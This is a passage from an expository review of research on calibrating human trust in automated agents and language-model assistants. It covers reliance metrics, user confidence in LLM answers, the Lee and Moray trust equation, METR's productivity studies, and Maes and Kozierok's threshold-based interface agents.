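The simplest way to measure trust is to ask people how much they trust the agent. But a trust score alone cannot show whether that trust is calibrated, because calibration depends on how trust compares with the agent's reliability. A woman who rates her trust in a mail agent at 5 out of 7 may be trusting it too much if it loses one invoice in ten, or too little if it loses one in ten thousand. Even if researchers know how many invoices the agent loses, they have no agreed way to convert 5 out of 7 into a percentage.

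Questionnaires are more useful for tracking changes in trust than for predicting what people will do. If an agent gets much worse and a user's trust score stays at 5, her trust has poor resolution, whatever a 5 means. De Visser and colleagues describe a study in which people questioned a GPT-based agent about moral problems. The participants rated the agent as highly trustworthy but had little intention of relying on it.

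People who score high on a trust questionnaire don't necessarily behave carelessly. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment that used a questionnaire to measure complacency, meaning a general readiness to trust automation. In one condition, people who scored as highly complacent detected 53.4% of the automation's failures, while the others detected 18.7%.

Many researchers therefore record both whether people accept an agent's advice and whether the advice was right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) defines over-reliance as accepting wrong advice and under-reliance as rejecting right advice. The rates of over-reliance and under-reliance distinguish Ana from Ben, which the averages could not do. Ana accepts 80% of the wrong answers and rejects 20% of the right ones, while Ben accepts 10% of the wrong answers and rejects 2.5% of the right ones.

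Studies that measure reliance this way are still fairly rare. Raees and Papangelis started with 729 search results from 2018 onwards and ended with 22 studies that met their criteria. They excluded several that recorded only how often people agreed with the AI or changed their minds because of it. Agreement is a weak measure of reliance because a person who gives the same answer as the AI may have reached it independently.

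To deal with this, 20 of the 22 studies used a procedure with several steps. People typically answered first, then saw the advice and answered again, so the researcher could see what the advice changed. But people who have already committed to an answer may treat advice differently from people who open an assistant because they don't know the answer. The participants in 20 of the studies were also novices, so the results may not carry over to experts such as an accountant checking a spreadsheet.

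The definitions vary too. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), which studied teams answering questions with the help of two AIs, counted over-reliance only when people who had been right at first switched to a wrong answer. This happened in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right. Teams missed 3.9% of opportunities to benefit from correct advice. The higher second figure may not mean that undertrust was the bigger problem, because the two are percentages of different things. Over-reliance rose above 10% when both AIs agreed on the same wrong answer, a danger that the overall rate hides.

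Researchers can also learn little from acceptance rates about why someone rejected good advice. The person may have trusted the agent too little, had a better source, or been confident in their own ability. Researchers can calculate the rates only for tasks whose answers they already know, which excludes much of what people ask assistants to do.

### Confidence in a language model's answers

Another method is to ask people how likely each answer is to be right, and compare their estimates with how often the agent is right. Unlike trust scores, these estimates are on the same scale as accuracy. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) used this method to compare users' confidence in a language model's answers with the model's own confidence. Steyvers described the problem as a "disconnect" between what the models know and what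 people think they know (UC Irvine, 2025).

The researchers gave exam-style multiple-choice questions to two models, GPT-3.5 and PaLM2. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word or symbol, so they took the probability of the model's chosen letter, compared with the other options, as its confidence. For trivia questions with short answers, they used GPT-4o, which first gave an answer and then judged whether it was true. They took the probability it assigned to "true" as its confidence.

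The study's 301 participants each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and usually its explanation, but never the model's probabilities. For each question they estimated the chance that the answer was right, and those who had multiple-choice questions then chose an answer themselves. The 122 people in the first experiment saw the models' usual explanations, while the 179 in the second saw versions that varied in length and in how confident they sounded.

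To measure calibration, Steyvers and colleagues sorted the estimates into bands and compared the average confidence in each band with the accuracy of the answers in it:

*calibration error = sum over all bands of (share of answers in the band × gap between average confidence and accuracy)*

If participants gave 20 answers a 90% chance of being right and only 12 of them were, the gap in that band would be 30 percentage points, or 0.30. A perfect score is zero.

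They measured resolution for single answers with AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. Calibration error and AUC are both needed, because a user who always said "80%" about an agent that was right 80% of the time would have no calibration error but an AUC of 0.5.

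| Whose confidence | GPT-3.5: error / AUC | PaLM2: error / AUC | GPT-4o: error / AUC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The model's own | 0.10 / 0.75 | 0.15 / 0.75 | 0.14 / 0.78 |
| Users', with normal explanations | 0.26 / 0.59 | 0.29 / 0.60 | 0.17 / 0.59 |
| Users', with wording matched to the model's confidence | 0.15 / 0.69 | 0.23 / 0.65 | 0.11 / 0.69 |

With normal explanations, users of GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 had much larger calibration errors than the models did, mainly because they overestimated the answers' accuracy. Users of GPT-4o had calibration errors nearly as small as the model's. But their AUC was as low as the other users', so they could still barely tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Like Ana, they were better at judging the agent as a whole than at judging individual answers.

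The overconfidence may come partly from how the researchers chose the questions. They wanted the models' confidence to vary widely, so they included many questions that the models found hard. GPT-4o was right on 85% of a sample of 5,000 trivia questions but on only 63% of those in the experiment. A participant who expected its usual performance would have looked overconfident. This affects the AUC less, because the AUC depends on whether people rate right answers above wrong ones, not on how high their ratings are overall.

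People were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in those with short ones, and least confident in those with no explanation. For GPT-3.5, the median long explanation had 115 words and the median short one 34, while the briefest version gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". The extra words didn't help people judge the answers. Across the three models, the AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the briefest version. A user who takes length as a sign of care is therefore relying on something any model can produce, whether or not its answer is right.

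How confident the wording sounded also had a strong effect, and this effect could be useful. If a model wrote "I am not sure" only when its own confidence was low, users would have a reason to doubt the answers more likely to be wrong. Steyvers and colleagues estimated the benefit by reanalyzing the second experiment, in which the wording didn't depend on the model's confidence, and keeping only the ratings where the two happened to match. Calibration error fell for all three models, and the AUC rose to between 0.65 and 0.69.

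Those figures probably overstate the gain somewhat, because the researchers chose the cut-offs between low, medium and high confidence that gave the best results on the same data. For GPT-3.5, the average over all the cut-offs they tried was an AUC of 0.65 and an error of 0.20, which is still better than the 0.59 and 0.26 that users managed with normal explanations. But nobody in the study used an assistant that adjusted its wording as it went along.

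Matched wording did not help people choose better answers on the multiple-choice questions. They chose the model's answer in 82% of cases. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of the same questions. They could recognise a doubtful answer but didn't have a better one. Better resolution may still be useful outside an experiment, where people might look up the answer or ask somebody, but users need some such way to find it.

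A model's own confidence is a limited guide to whether its answers are correct. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulates a model with well-calibrated confidence and an AUC of 0.71, a little below the values Steyvers and colleagues found. To cut its errors from 25% to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, the model would have to discard 52% of its valid ones. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a preregistered study of commercial models, finds that they are still overconfident on average. Wording that faithfully reported a model's confidence would pass this overconfidence on to the user.

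Asking people for percentages also assumes that they all mean the same thing by them. In interviews for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), some people took a chatbot's confidence percentage to be the chance that its response was correct. Others thought it was the proportion of the response that was accurate, or the proportion based on the cited source, and several switched between meanings in the same interview. These people were interpreting the chatbot's figure, but the same confusion could affect their own estimates. This confusion matters much more for a page of travel advice with one mistake in it than for a one-word trivia answer.

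### A newer test, and a disagreement over what to count

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked a similar question about a newer kind of model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before answering. They gave high school graduates difficult science and mathematics problems with answers from DeepSeek R1. Each person judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment. Five groups of 25 people saw different kinds of explanation or none.

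People who saw only the answers judged them correctly 53.8% of the time, barely better than chance. The best groups reached 60.4%. These results agree with the low AUC figures in the earlier study, although the participants here were chosen because they couldn't solve the problems themselves.

Palod and colleagues also calculated false trust, the share of answers people judged to be right that were wrong. By this measure, false trust was highest, at 47.3%, among people who saw no explanation, and it was 41.9% among those who saw the model's reasoning. They still concluded that seeing the reasoning increased false trust.

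The results are clearer with two separate measures, the share of wrong answers that people accepted and the share of accepted answers that were wrong. The paper's other figures imply that people accepted about 53% of the wrong answers without an explanation and about 55% when they saw the reasoning. By the first measure, the reasoning did slightly more harm, but each group had only about 100 wrong answers, so the difference is two judgments. People who saw the reasoning also accepted 76% of the right answers, compared with 61% without it, so wrong answers made up a smaller share of everything they accepted.

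False trust also depends heavily on how often the model is wrong. The researchers made it wrong half the time because people who accept everything from a nearly perfect model will rarely accept a wrong answer. If the participants who saw no explanation had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates from a model that was right 90% of the time, their false trust would have been about 9% instead of 47%, even though they would have been no better at spotting mistakes. Two studies can be compared on this measure only if their models are about equally accurate.

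### When mistakes differ in cost

A more basic objection is that matching trust to average reliability is the wrong aim when some mistakes do far more harm than others. Suppose a mail agent handles 980 of 1,000 messages correctly. Keeping a newsletter it should have deleted wastes a few seconds of its user's time, but deleting an invoice may lose her a client. She can't decide from the 98% figure alone whether to let it delete anything. Milewski and Lewis's claim that too much trust is exactly as dangerous as too little also looks wrong for invoices.

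The usual reply is that trust should match what the agent can do, while reliance should also depend on how much harm a mistake would do. On this view, a user who lets the agent delete newsletters but not invoices isn't undertrusting it. This distinction fits Marsh's idea that riskier tasks need more trust. Some agents apply the same principle by using a higher confidence threshold when a mistake would do more harm.

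This reply is right, but it works only if her trust is specific enough to reflect how good the agent is at the particular job she is thinking of giving it. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 messages are invoices, and 15 of the agent's 20 mistakes are among them. The agent is then right about 99.5% of the other messages but only 70% of the invoices. If she weighs the harm of losing an invoice against a 2% chance of error, she will take far too great a risk, even though 2% is the correct average.

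The distinction also complicates the measurement of reliance. Counting the rejection of right advice as under-reliance treats sensible caution as a fault, and a plain accuracy score gives every mistake the same weight. In the study by Palod and colleagues, accuracy was 60.4% both for people who saw the model's reasoning and for people who saw arguments for and against its answer. The reasoning group scored higher on a measure that balances the two kinds of error (0.658 to 0.631), but lower on a version that penalises accepting wrong answers more heavily (0.589 to 0.606). The differences are small for groups of 25, but they show that a researcher has to decide how much weight to give each kind of mistake before saying which design is better.

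Good calibration may also make little difference to the outcome. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) reports that calibrated trust alone has not reliably led to better performance, and that calibration doesn't matter when the person and the AI tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. If the user and the agent misread the same invoices, knowing exactly when to doubt the agent doesn't help her, because she would make the same mistakes.

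The National Academies also point out that people can be right to rely on an AI that does a job worse than they would, if it frees them for something more important. A woman who lets a mediocre agent file her newsletters while she deals with a client has made a good decision. An experiment that measured only the filing would count it as over-reliance each time she accepted a misfiled newsletter.

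## How trust grows and falls with experience

People form an opinion of an agent before they use it and revise that opinion as they watch it work. Their trust doesn't always become more accurate, because they see only part of the agent's work and often never learn whether it was right.

### Trust before any experience

People can trust a mail agent a little or a lot before they ever use it. Jieun Lee's *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020) summarises a 2015 review by Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir of where this initial trust comes from. It depends on a person's general tendency to trust automation, on circumstances such as workload and risk, and on what the person already knows, including the system's reputation and their experience of similar technology.

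Initial trust can be little more than a hunch. Holliday, Wilson and Stumpf (2016), in *User Trust in Intelligent Systems*, asked 15 people how far they trusted AutoCoder, a program that labels passages in interview transcripts, before it had labelled anything. One woman said she wouldn't trust it until she saw results. A man said he had "no reason to trust it but I'm quite confident for some reason".

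Personality may have little effect on how much people trust software. In *Second Chance for a First Impression?* (Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues, 2021), 201 people used a house-hunting program three times in a week. Of the seven personal characteristics tested, only age and a liking for technology were related to trust in the program, and both effects were small. Readiness to trust made no detectable difference, but the questionnaire measured readiness to trust other people, which may be a separate trait from readiness to trust software.

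A new user can also draw on other people's experience with an agent. Sassone, in *Foundations of Computational Trust*, defines reputation as a perception that an agent creates through its past actions, calculated from what others have observed. Reputation provides real information about the agent, which Marsh's formulas lacked when a user had no history with it. But other users may have given the agent different work, and a single rating hides such differences.

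Reputations also go out of date. Suppose an assistant gets 950 of its first 1,000 answers right. Its maker then changes the underlying model, and it gets only 25 of the next 50 right. Its overall record is still 93%, although its recent accuracy is 50%. A rating system can give old reports less weight, but the score then depends on fewer reports and is easier to distort.

What people hear about a system before using it can affect their behaviour as well as their opinion. In a driving experiment that Jieun Lee describes, one group received an introduction that encouraged them to trust an automated car, and they paid less attention than drivers whose introduction did not. They monitored the car less before they had any experience of their own to justify doing so.

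### The pasteurisation plant

The best-known early experiments on how trust changes used a simulated dairy. Muir and Moray ran one set, and Moray ran another with John Lee, who later wrote the review *Trust in automation* with Katrina See. Operators had to pasteurise as much milk as possible. A pump sent milk from a vat to a heater. Milk heated to between 70 and 85°C counted as output, colder milk returned to the vat, and hotter milk burned and was wasted. In Muir and Moray's version, operators always ran the heater by hand but could either set the pump's rate themselves or leave the pump on automatic.

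Muir and Moray introduced faults into both the pump and its display. The pump might deliver the wrong amount of milk, or it might work perfectly while the display showed the wrong figure. Both kinds of fault lowered trust. Operators used the automatic pump when they trusted it and otherwise worked by hand. The more they trusted it, the less they monitored it.

Jieun Lee rebuilt the plant and repeated the experiment with twelve male students, more than the original study had. Each trained for at least eight sessions, then ran nine versions of the plant and rated their trust on a 100-point scale after every run. The pump either delivered the requested rate, delivered 10% too much, or varied at random around the requested rate, and the display was either accurate or wrong in the same two ways. Three students let the vat run out of control, so the results come from the other nine.

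The display affected trust more than the pump did. Trust averaged 74.7 when the pump was perfect but its display fluctuated at random, and 84.9 when the pump fluctuated but the display was accurate. The students had good reason not to worry about the fluctuating pump, since they scored as well with it as with the perfect one. But they trusted a perfect pump less when they saw it through a bad display. Faults in the pump had no clear effect on overall trust, unlike in the original study, though nine people are too few to rule out a modest one. The students' trust also rested on dependability throughout, whereas Muir and Moray's operators relied on faith at the start.

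### Lee and Moray's equation

Lee and Moray wanted to describe how trust moves from one run to the next. They collected operators' ratings while the plant developed faults, and fitted an equation to them that they called a "trust transfer function". Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, a US Air Force report, give its coefficients. With the products multiplied out, it reads:

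*trust = 0.570 × previous trust − 0.740 × current fault + 0.296 × previous fault + 0.062 × current performance − 0.013 × previous performance*

Trust is measured on a scale from 1 to 10. Performance is a percentage of the best the operator and the automation could achieve together. A fault is a gap between what the operator requested and what the machine delivered. Faults are coded from 1 to 4, for average gaps of 15%, 20%, 30% and 35%.

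The term for previous trust carries 57% of the last rating into the next one. Each step on the fault scale subtracts 0.74 points for a current fault, and each percentage point of current performance adds 0.062. A 20% fault therefore lowers trust by about 1.5 points at once, as much as a 24-point drop in performance would, even if the operator keeps output steady. People were reacting to the fault itself as well as to its effect on performance.

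The two remaining terms correct for trust carried over from the previous run, which is why their signs have a previous fault raising trust and good previous performance lowering it. A fault in the previous run has already lowered trust in that run, and 57% of that loss carries over. The carry-over alone would lower current trust by 0.42 points per step, but the previous-fault term adds back 0.296, leaving a loss of about 0.13. The previous-performance term similarly reduces the gain carried over from good performance.

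To see what this implies for recovery, suppose the plant has been running steadily at 80% performance without faults. The equation gives a trust of 9.1 for this state. A 20% fault then appears, and performance drops to 60% for one run before the operator brings it back to 80%.

| Run | Trust if the fault lasts one run | Trust if the fault continues |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before the fault | 9.1 | 9.1 |
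| 1 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| 2 | 8.4 | 6.9 |
| 3 | 8.7 | 7.0 |
| 4 | 8.9 | 7.0 |

If the fault goes away, the operator regains most of her trust in the next run and the rest over several more. If it stays, she regains a little as she learns to work round it, and then her trust levels off well below where it started. This fits Jieun Lee's account of the experiments, in which trust was lowest when a fault first appeared and rose while the fault continued, but not to its earlier level. John Lee's doctoral thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), likewise reports that the effects of both brief and continuing faults spread over several trials. Later writers often cite this work for the claim that trust recovers slowly, but on these coefficients that is truer of a continuing fault than of a brief one.

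The equation describes the data it came from and shouldn't be applied far beyond that data. If performance holds steady above about 88%, the equation predicts trust above 10, the top of the scale. It also has no term for how much trust the machine deserved.

Moray told Raeth and Reising that adding earlier runs to the equation didn't make it fit better. Raeth and Reising added a longer memory anyway, because they wanted to model fighter pilots and suspected that experienced ones take more of a system's history into account. In a simulated mission with seven failures, the inexperienced pilot's trust fell to 14% of its maximum and the experienced pilot's to 19%. The inexperienced pilot also regained 90% trust about 17 minutes sooner. Nobody measured real pilots, so these figures only show what follows from that assumption. Still, they illustrate a trade-off any user faces. Someone who judges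 an agent by its last few results reacts quickly when it really gets worse, but also overreacts to a few unusual failures.

### Trust and self-confidence

An operator who trusts an automatic pump may still prefer to run it by hand. Lee and Moray proposed that the choice depends on both trust in the automation and confidence in one's own manual skill. In 1994 they reported that people tend to use automation when their trust exceeds their self-confidence. In John Lee's thesis, an equation with ratings of trust and self-confidence and a term for each person's habitual preference accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in how much operators used three automatic controllers. The habitual preferences matched people's general attitudes to automation, so those attitudes had persisted despite practice.

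The same comparison explains why one person may use an assistant for some tasks but not others. A woman who speaks good French but no Japanese might write her own letters to Paris and have the assistant write those to Tokyo, even if she thinks it equally good at both languages. Even if her trust in the assistant is well calibrated, she will turn down help that would have improved her letters if she overrates her French.

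The operators in the dairy seem to have made this kind of mistake. Lee and Moray (1992), in *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, looked at what people did just before severe accidents. Operators switched to manual control when faults made automatic control impossible, but very few switched to automatic when disturbances interfered with manual control, and some carried on by hand until the plant failed catastrophically. Overconfidence is one explanation, though people in trouble may also be reluctant to give up the controls.

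This choice affects what a user can learn next. John Lee found that operators checked automation more often when they distrusted it, which agrees with Muir and Moray's finding that monitoring falls as trust rises. People who trust an agent may therefore not notice when it gets worse, which is the risk in Norman's idea of turning down an agent's reports. Someone who distrusts her mail agent and turns it off also can't discover that the next version is better. Victor Riley, who studied pilots' use of automation, told Raeth and Reising that a pilot who can do the job by hand will turn the automation off quickly when it fails and turn it back on more slowly when it recovers.

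### From control rooms to agents

The dairy's pump was a control system, not a software agent. It kept milk flowing at a set rate, with no model of its user and no need to infer what the user wanted. Its operators had trained for hours and could watch the results on the screen as they happened.

Agent researchers borrowed the results because the operator's position resembled that of someone using a mail agent. Both supervise a machine that acts for them and must decide when to take the work back. Lee and See built this resemblance into their definition of trust, in which an "agent" can be automation or another person who acts on someone's behalf. Agent researchers also had little other research to draw on. *Developing Trust with Intelligent Agents* (Elofson, 2001), an exploratory study, cites Muir's 1987 article and the work on trust within couples. Its abstract argues from the benefits of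 trust between people, for example in labour relations and problem solving, and reports no findings about people using agents.

Some of the borrowed ideas have held up in settings closer to software agents. In *Inferring Trust From Users' Behaviours* (Daronnat, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2021), 30 people played a game in which they shot down missiles while an agent helped them aim. Some agents always missed in the same direction, for example high and to the right, while others missed in all directions. The researchers matched the two kinds for accuracy, so that the agents would hit equally often if they played alone. People trusted and relied on the predictable agents more, and did better with them. The extra trust looks deserved, because a player who knows that the agent aims too high can correct for it.

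Applying the dairy findings to software agents is riskier when the user can't see the agent's mistakes. In the dairy, a faulty pump soon showed in the level of the vat. When a shopping agent overlooks a cheaper flight, its user sees no sign of the mistake and may even trust the agent more.

### Visible errors and explanations

When people do see an agent's mistakes, they may react too strongly. In *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (2003), Mary Dzindolet and her colleagues had people look for a camouflaged soldier in photographs, with an automated aid that gave its own answer. People with little experience of the aid considered it trustworthy, but after seeing it make errors they distrusted it, even if it was reliable. A user who remembers the aid's mistakes may forget how many she would have made herself.

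Dzindolet and her colleagues then told some participants why the aid might make errors. These participants trusted and relied on the aid more, even when this wasn't warranted. Such an explanation helps calibrate trust only if it lets people predict the errors. A user who learns that her mail agent misreads scanned invoices can check the scans. If she learns only that all such programs sometimes make mistakes, she has a reason to excuse the agent's errors but can't tell which messages to check.

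Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2024), in *The Journey or the Destination*, found a similar cushioning effect with a robot in a virtual military mission. When the robot departed from the route its 82 human partners had learned to expect, their trust dropped if it gave no reason and stayed level if it explained the change. The mission then turned out either better or worse than the original plan would have. Participants could see this outcome clearly, and it affected their trust about equally with and without the explanation.

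### First impressions and repair

The dairy experiments, like most later ones, followed people who kept working with the same machine. People use assistants on and off, and may forget a mistake or dwell on it in the days between sessions. Tolmeijer and colleagues therefore spread their house-hunting study over three sessions. In each session, participants twice had to find the one house among twelve that met a client's requirements, such as a rent limit and a nearby supermarket, and earned a bonus for getting it right. They could search by hand or ask the program for a suggestion. The program was either right or wrong for a whole session, and eight groups of about 25 people covered every possible order of right and wrong sessions.

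People whose program was right in all three sessions trusted it most. When the program was right in only one session, average trust over the week was higher if that session came first than if it came last. If it came last, average trust was not clearly higher than among people whose program was always wrong. Tolmeijer and colleagues concluded that first impressions matter a great deal and that trying to recover trust after a bad start may be futile.

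The averages don't quite support this. If trust carries over between sessions, as it did between runs in the dairy, a good first session can raise all three of a person's ratings, while a good last session can raise only the last. The group with the good start would then average higher even if first impressions had no extra effect. A fairer test would compare the groups' trust some time after both had seen the same amount of good and bad advice.

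Another group also came to trust the program more after a bad start. The program was wrong in the first session and right in the next two, and trust rose after each of those two. The group's average trust didn't differ reliably from that of the groups whose single bad session came later. The researchers suggest that people may forgive early mistakes if a program seems to be learning. Jieun Lee cites studies of automated cars that also found full recovery. In one, drivers' trust dipped just after the car asked them to take over, but otherwise kept rising as they experienced more driving without errors.

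Trust can recover only if people keep using the program. In the first house-hunting task, 54% of the people whose program was always wrong asked it for a suggestion. By the last task only 29% did, so most of them would not have noticed if the program had improved that day. The damage to trust is smaller when the errors stop sooner, or when working without the program is tedious enough that people try it again.

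Researchers can miss such changes by measuring trust only once. Holliday and colleagues had AutoCoder prompt its users to report their trust at intervals during a session of 60 to 90 minutes. Two people who saw explanations for its labels began with little trust, gained some as the program seemed to learn, and then returned to their starting level. One of them decided that he had been too optimistic. A single questionnaire at the end would have missed this rise and fall. Two others, who saw no explanations, trusted the program less and less because they couldn't work out what it was doing. The researchers picked these four people as typical of their groups, but the groups did not differ significantly in overall trust.

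### When experience calibrates trust

Using an agent teaches people how good it is only if they learn whether it was right. The house hunters could find out in a few clicks by comparing the suggested house with the client's requirements. Across the study, people who asked for a suggestion submitted 62% of the right ones and 15% of the wrong ones. They could already tell right suggestions from wrong ones in the first task, when they had no experience of the program, because they checked the houses rather than relying on a general opinion of the program.

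Without feedback, even long experience may be useless, as in the experiments described earlier where an adviser that was always wrong stayed as persuasive as one that was always right. In ordinary work, feedback is often late or incomplete. A woman may discover in April that her mail agent deleted an invoice in January, after it has handled thousands of other messages and she has stopped checking. She may also notice only the junk it leaves in her inbox, because she won't see the real messages it deleted unless she looks for them. She could then come to think the agent is too cautious about deleting mail when it is deleting too much.

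A user cannot answer some questions about an agent just by watching it closely, such as whether it saves her time, because she does not know how long the same job would have taken without it. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested this in 2025 with 16 experienced programmers working on open-source projects they knew well. The programmers supplied 246 real tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI tools on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with the tools, but the programmers had expected the tools to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed the saving had been 20%.

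These experts got constant feedback on the tools' code, because they could read and test it. They could have been well calibrated about its quality while being badly wrong about speed. Each of them did each task only once, so they could not compare times for the same task. Practice barely changed their estimate, which went from 24% to 20%.

Sixteen people working on familiar projects with the tools of early 2025 can't represent programmers in general, and the tools have since changed. In February 2026, METR reported on a later round of the experiment. Programmers returning from the first study were an estimated 18% faster with AI, with a margin of error from 38% faster to 9% slower. Newly recruited programmers were an estimated 4% faster, and again the data couldn't rule out a slowdown.

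METR considered the new figures unreliable and thought the true gain was probably larger. Some programmers had declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and others had held back tasks they weren't willing to do by hand, which were probably the ones where the tools helped most. A programmer who believed all along that AI saved her 20% of her time may therefore have become roughly right because the tools improved, without getting any better at judging them. To find out, she would have to do some of her work without AI, as METR had asked, and fewer programmers are now willing to do that.

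## Handing over work by degrees

If an agent predicts what a user is about to do and she then does the job herself, she can see at once whether the prediction was right and learn how good the agent is at little risk. *Learning Interface Agents* (Maes and Kozierok, 1993) describes a mail agent and a calendar agent that started this way. They watched before they suggested anything, and acted alone only when their users allowed it.

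Maes and Kozierok had two reasons for the slow start. First, they agreed with Shneiderman that a sophisticated agent that worked independently from the first day would leave its user feeling she had lost control. If its abilities grew gradually, she would have time to work out how it made decisions. The second reason was that the agent needed to learn what she wanted. In some earlier systems, users wrote the rules themselves, so they had to notice when a rule would help, write it in a formal language and update it when their habits changed. In others, engineers entered large amounts of knowledge by hand, and users couldn't adapt the result to their own habits. An agent that learns by watching avoids both problems, but only if the work is repetitive and varies from person to person.

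### From watching to acting

The calendar agent recorded each invitation its user dealt with, pairing the situation with the action she took, such as accepting, declining or asking for another time. *A Learning Interface Agent for Scheduling Meetings* (Kozierok and Maes, 1992) described each situation by 32 details of the meeting, any conflicting meetings and the user's schedule for that day and week.

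When a new invitation arrived, the agent measured its distance from every stored situation by adding up the differences in these details. It learned from the user's behaviour how to measure and weight each difference. If she usually gave two colleagues the same answer, the agent treated their names as similar. If she accepted nearly everything her director proposed, the director's name got a heavy weight, so the director's invitations counted as close to one another even if the day and topic differed. The agent updated these statistics overnight because they took a long time to compute.

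It then took the closest few cases, five in the experiment, and scored each action that occurred among them, giving closer cases more weight. It predicted the action with the highest score.

The user could correct the agent by ignoring a suggestion, or by finding an action in its report and telling it not to do that again. She could also teach it with an invented example, such as by dragging a blank message from a certain sender into a folder. When the calendar agent predicted wrongly, it asked her whether its importance rating for a person or topic was wrong, and adjusted the rating if so.

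When its memory filled up, the agent deleted the oldest case. This helped it keep up with changing habits, but it could delete the cases of a yearly job before it needed them again.

### How the agent computed its confidence

The agent attached a confidence to each prediction:

*confidence = (1 − (d_pred ÷ n_pred) ÷ (d_other ÷ n_other)) × n_total ÷ m*

The terms are:

- *m* is the number of closest cases the agent considers.
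- *d_pred* is the distance to the closest case with the predicted action, and *d_other* is the distance to the closest case with a different action.
- *n_pred* is how many of the *m* cases lie within a maximum distance and have the predicted action.
- *n_other* is how many lie within that distance and have a different action, counted as at least 1.
- *n_total* is *n_pred* plus *n_other*.

Suppose the agent predicts that its user will accept an invitation. Four of the five closest cases are acceptances, the nearest at a distance of 2, and the fifth is a refusal at a distance of 3. All five lie within the maximum distance. Then *d_pred ÷ n_pred* is 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5, and *d_other ÷ n_other* is 3 ÷ 1 = 3. Dividing the first by the second gives about 0.17, so the confidence is (1 − 0.17) × 5 ÷ 5, or 0.83.

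The confidence drops quickly when the cases disagree. If the nearest distances stay the same, three acceptances and two refusals give a confidence of 0.56, while two acceptances and three refusals give zero. The last part of the formula lowers the confidence when the situation is unfamiliar. If only two acceptances and one refusal lie within the maximum distance, the confidence is 0.40, because the agent has found just three similar cases out of five.

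Both papers misstate when the result is negative, which could mislead anyone who rebuilds the agent. They say it is negative, and that the agent then treats it as zero, when *d_pred ÷ n_pred* is smaller than *d_other ÷ n_other*. It is actually negative when *d_pred ÷ n_pred* is larger. In the example, *d_pred ÷ n_pred* is smaller, 0.5 against 3, and the result is positive. The papers also define *n_other* as the "minimum of 1 or the number" of differing cases, which must mean at least 1, because otherwise the agent would divide by zero whenever no differing case was near.

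A confidence of 0.83 describes how close the remembered cases are to the current one and how much they agree, not the chance that the prediction is right. If the user started a new job yesterday, the agent could still be very confident in predictions based on habits she no longer has.

### Two thresholds for each action

The agent compared its confidence with two thresholds, "tell-me" and the higher "do-it". When its confidence fell between them, it offered a suggestion, which the user could accept or ignore. When its confidence was above "do-it", it acted without asking and recorded what it had done.

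The user set both thresholds separately for each kind of action. She might set the do-it threshold at 0.8 for accepting invitations and 0.95 for declining them, because a refusal is harder to take back. At a confidence of 0.83, the agent would accept an invitation by itself but only suggest declining one. Kozierok and Maes also imagined her adding a condition, such as letting the agent act alone only if the meeting is far enough away.

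The thresholds let the user rely on the agent for one job and not for another, which is the functional specificity that Lee and See later described. She can also wait to delegate anything until she feels sure of the agent's predictions. But she has to choose the thresholds, and she has little basis for choosing them until she has seen how often the agent is right at each level of confidence.

### The scheduling test

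Kozierok and Maes tested the calendar agents on several months of invented meetings. They imagined a professor, her director and six of her students, three graduate and three undergraduate. Each person had a regular schedule and preferred meeting times, mostly based on real people. The researchers made up a series of meeting requests, chose each invitee's response and gave both to the agents. They described eight people but reported results for seven agents.

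The results leave out each agent's first five predictions, which were essentially random. After that, wrong predictions became much rarer. Confidence rose for right predictions and stayed low for nearly all the wrong ones. Agents whose users had complicated habits had a harder task, but one of them, whose user disliked weekly meetings, did well because it saw many similar but separate requests. The agents also twice negotiated a meeting time for the whole group. Everyone could accept both times, though the second was less convenient for two people, and a manual check found no time that would have suited everybody better.

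How well an agent's confidence separates its right predictions from its wrong ones matters more for delegation than its overall accuracy. If wrong predictions nearly always have low confidence, a user can set the do-it threshold above them and let the agent act on predictions that exceed it. Kozierok and Maes planned to help users choose the threshold by showing them a graph of past predictions, marked as right or wrong. A user who relied on this graph would trust the agent based on its record rather than its appearance or its makers' promises.

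However, the test couldn't measure trust because it had no real users. The researchers invented the professor and her students, chose their responses, and measured only how well the agents predicted those responses. Maes and Kozierok expected the agents to learn more slowly from real people, who would be less consistent. They wrote that trust would grow as the suggestions improved, but the experiment couldn't show whether users would choose sensible thresholds or lower them too far after a month of good suggestions.

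### How high should a threshold be?

Even if the graph shows that the agent is right nine times out of ten when its confidence is above 0.8, the user still has to decide whether that is good enough. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz treated this as a problem in decision theory, in which an agent should act only if the expected result is better for the user than doing nothing.

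His calculation uses four outcomes. The user either wants the action or doesn't, and the agent either takes it or doesn't. Each outcome has a value, or utility, *u*. If *p* is the probability that she wants the action, the expected values are:

*acting = p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, unwanted)*

*not acting = p × u(don't act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(don't act, unwanted)*

The threshold is the probability at which the two are equal. Call the benefit of a right action the difference between acting and not acting when she wants it. Call the cost of a wrong action the difference between not acting and acting when she doesn't. Setting the two expressions equal gives *p × benefit = (1 − p) × cost*, and therefore:

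*threshold = cost of a wrong action ÷ (cost of a wrong action + benefit of a right one)*

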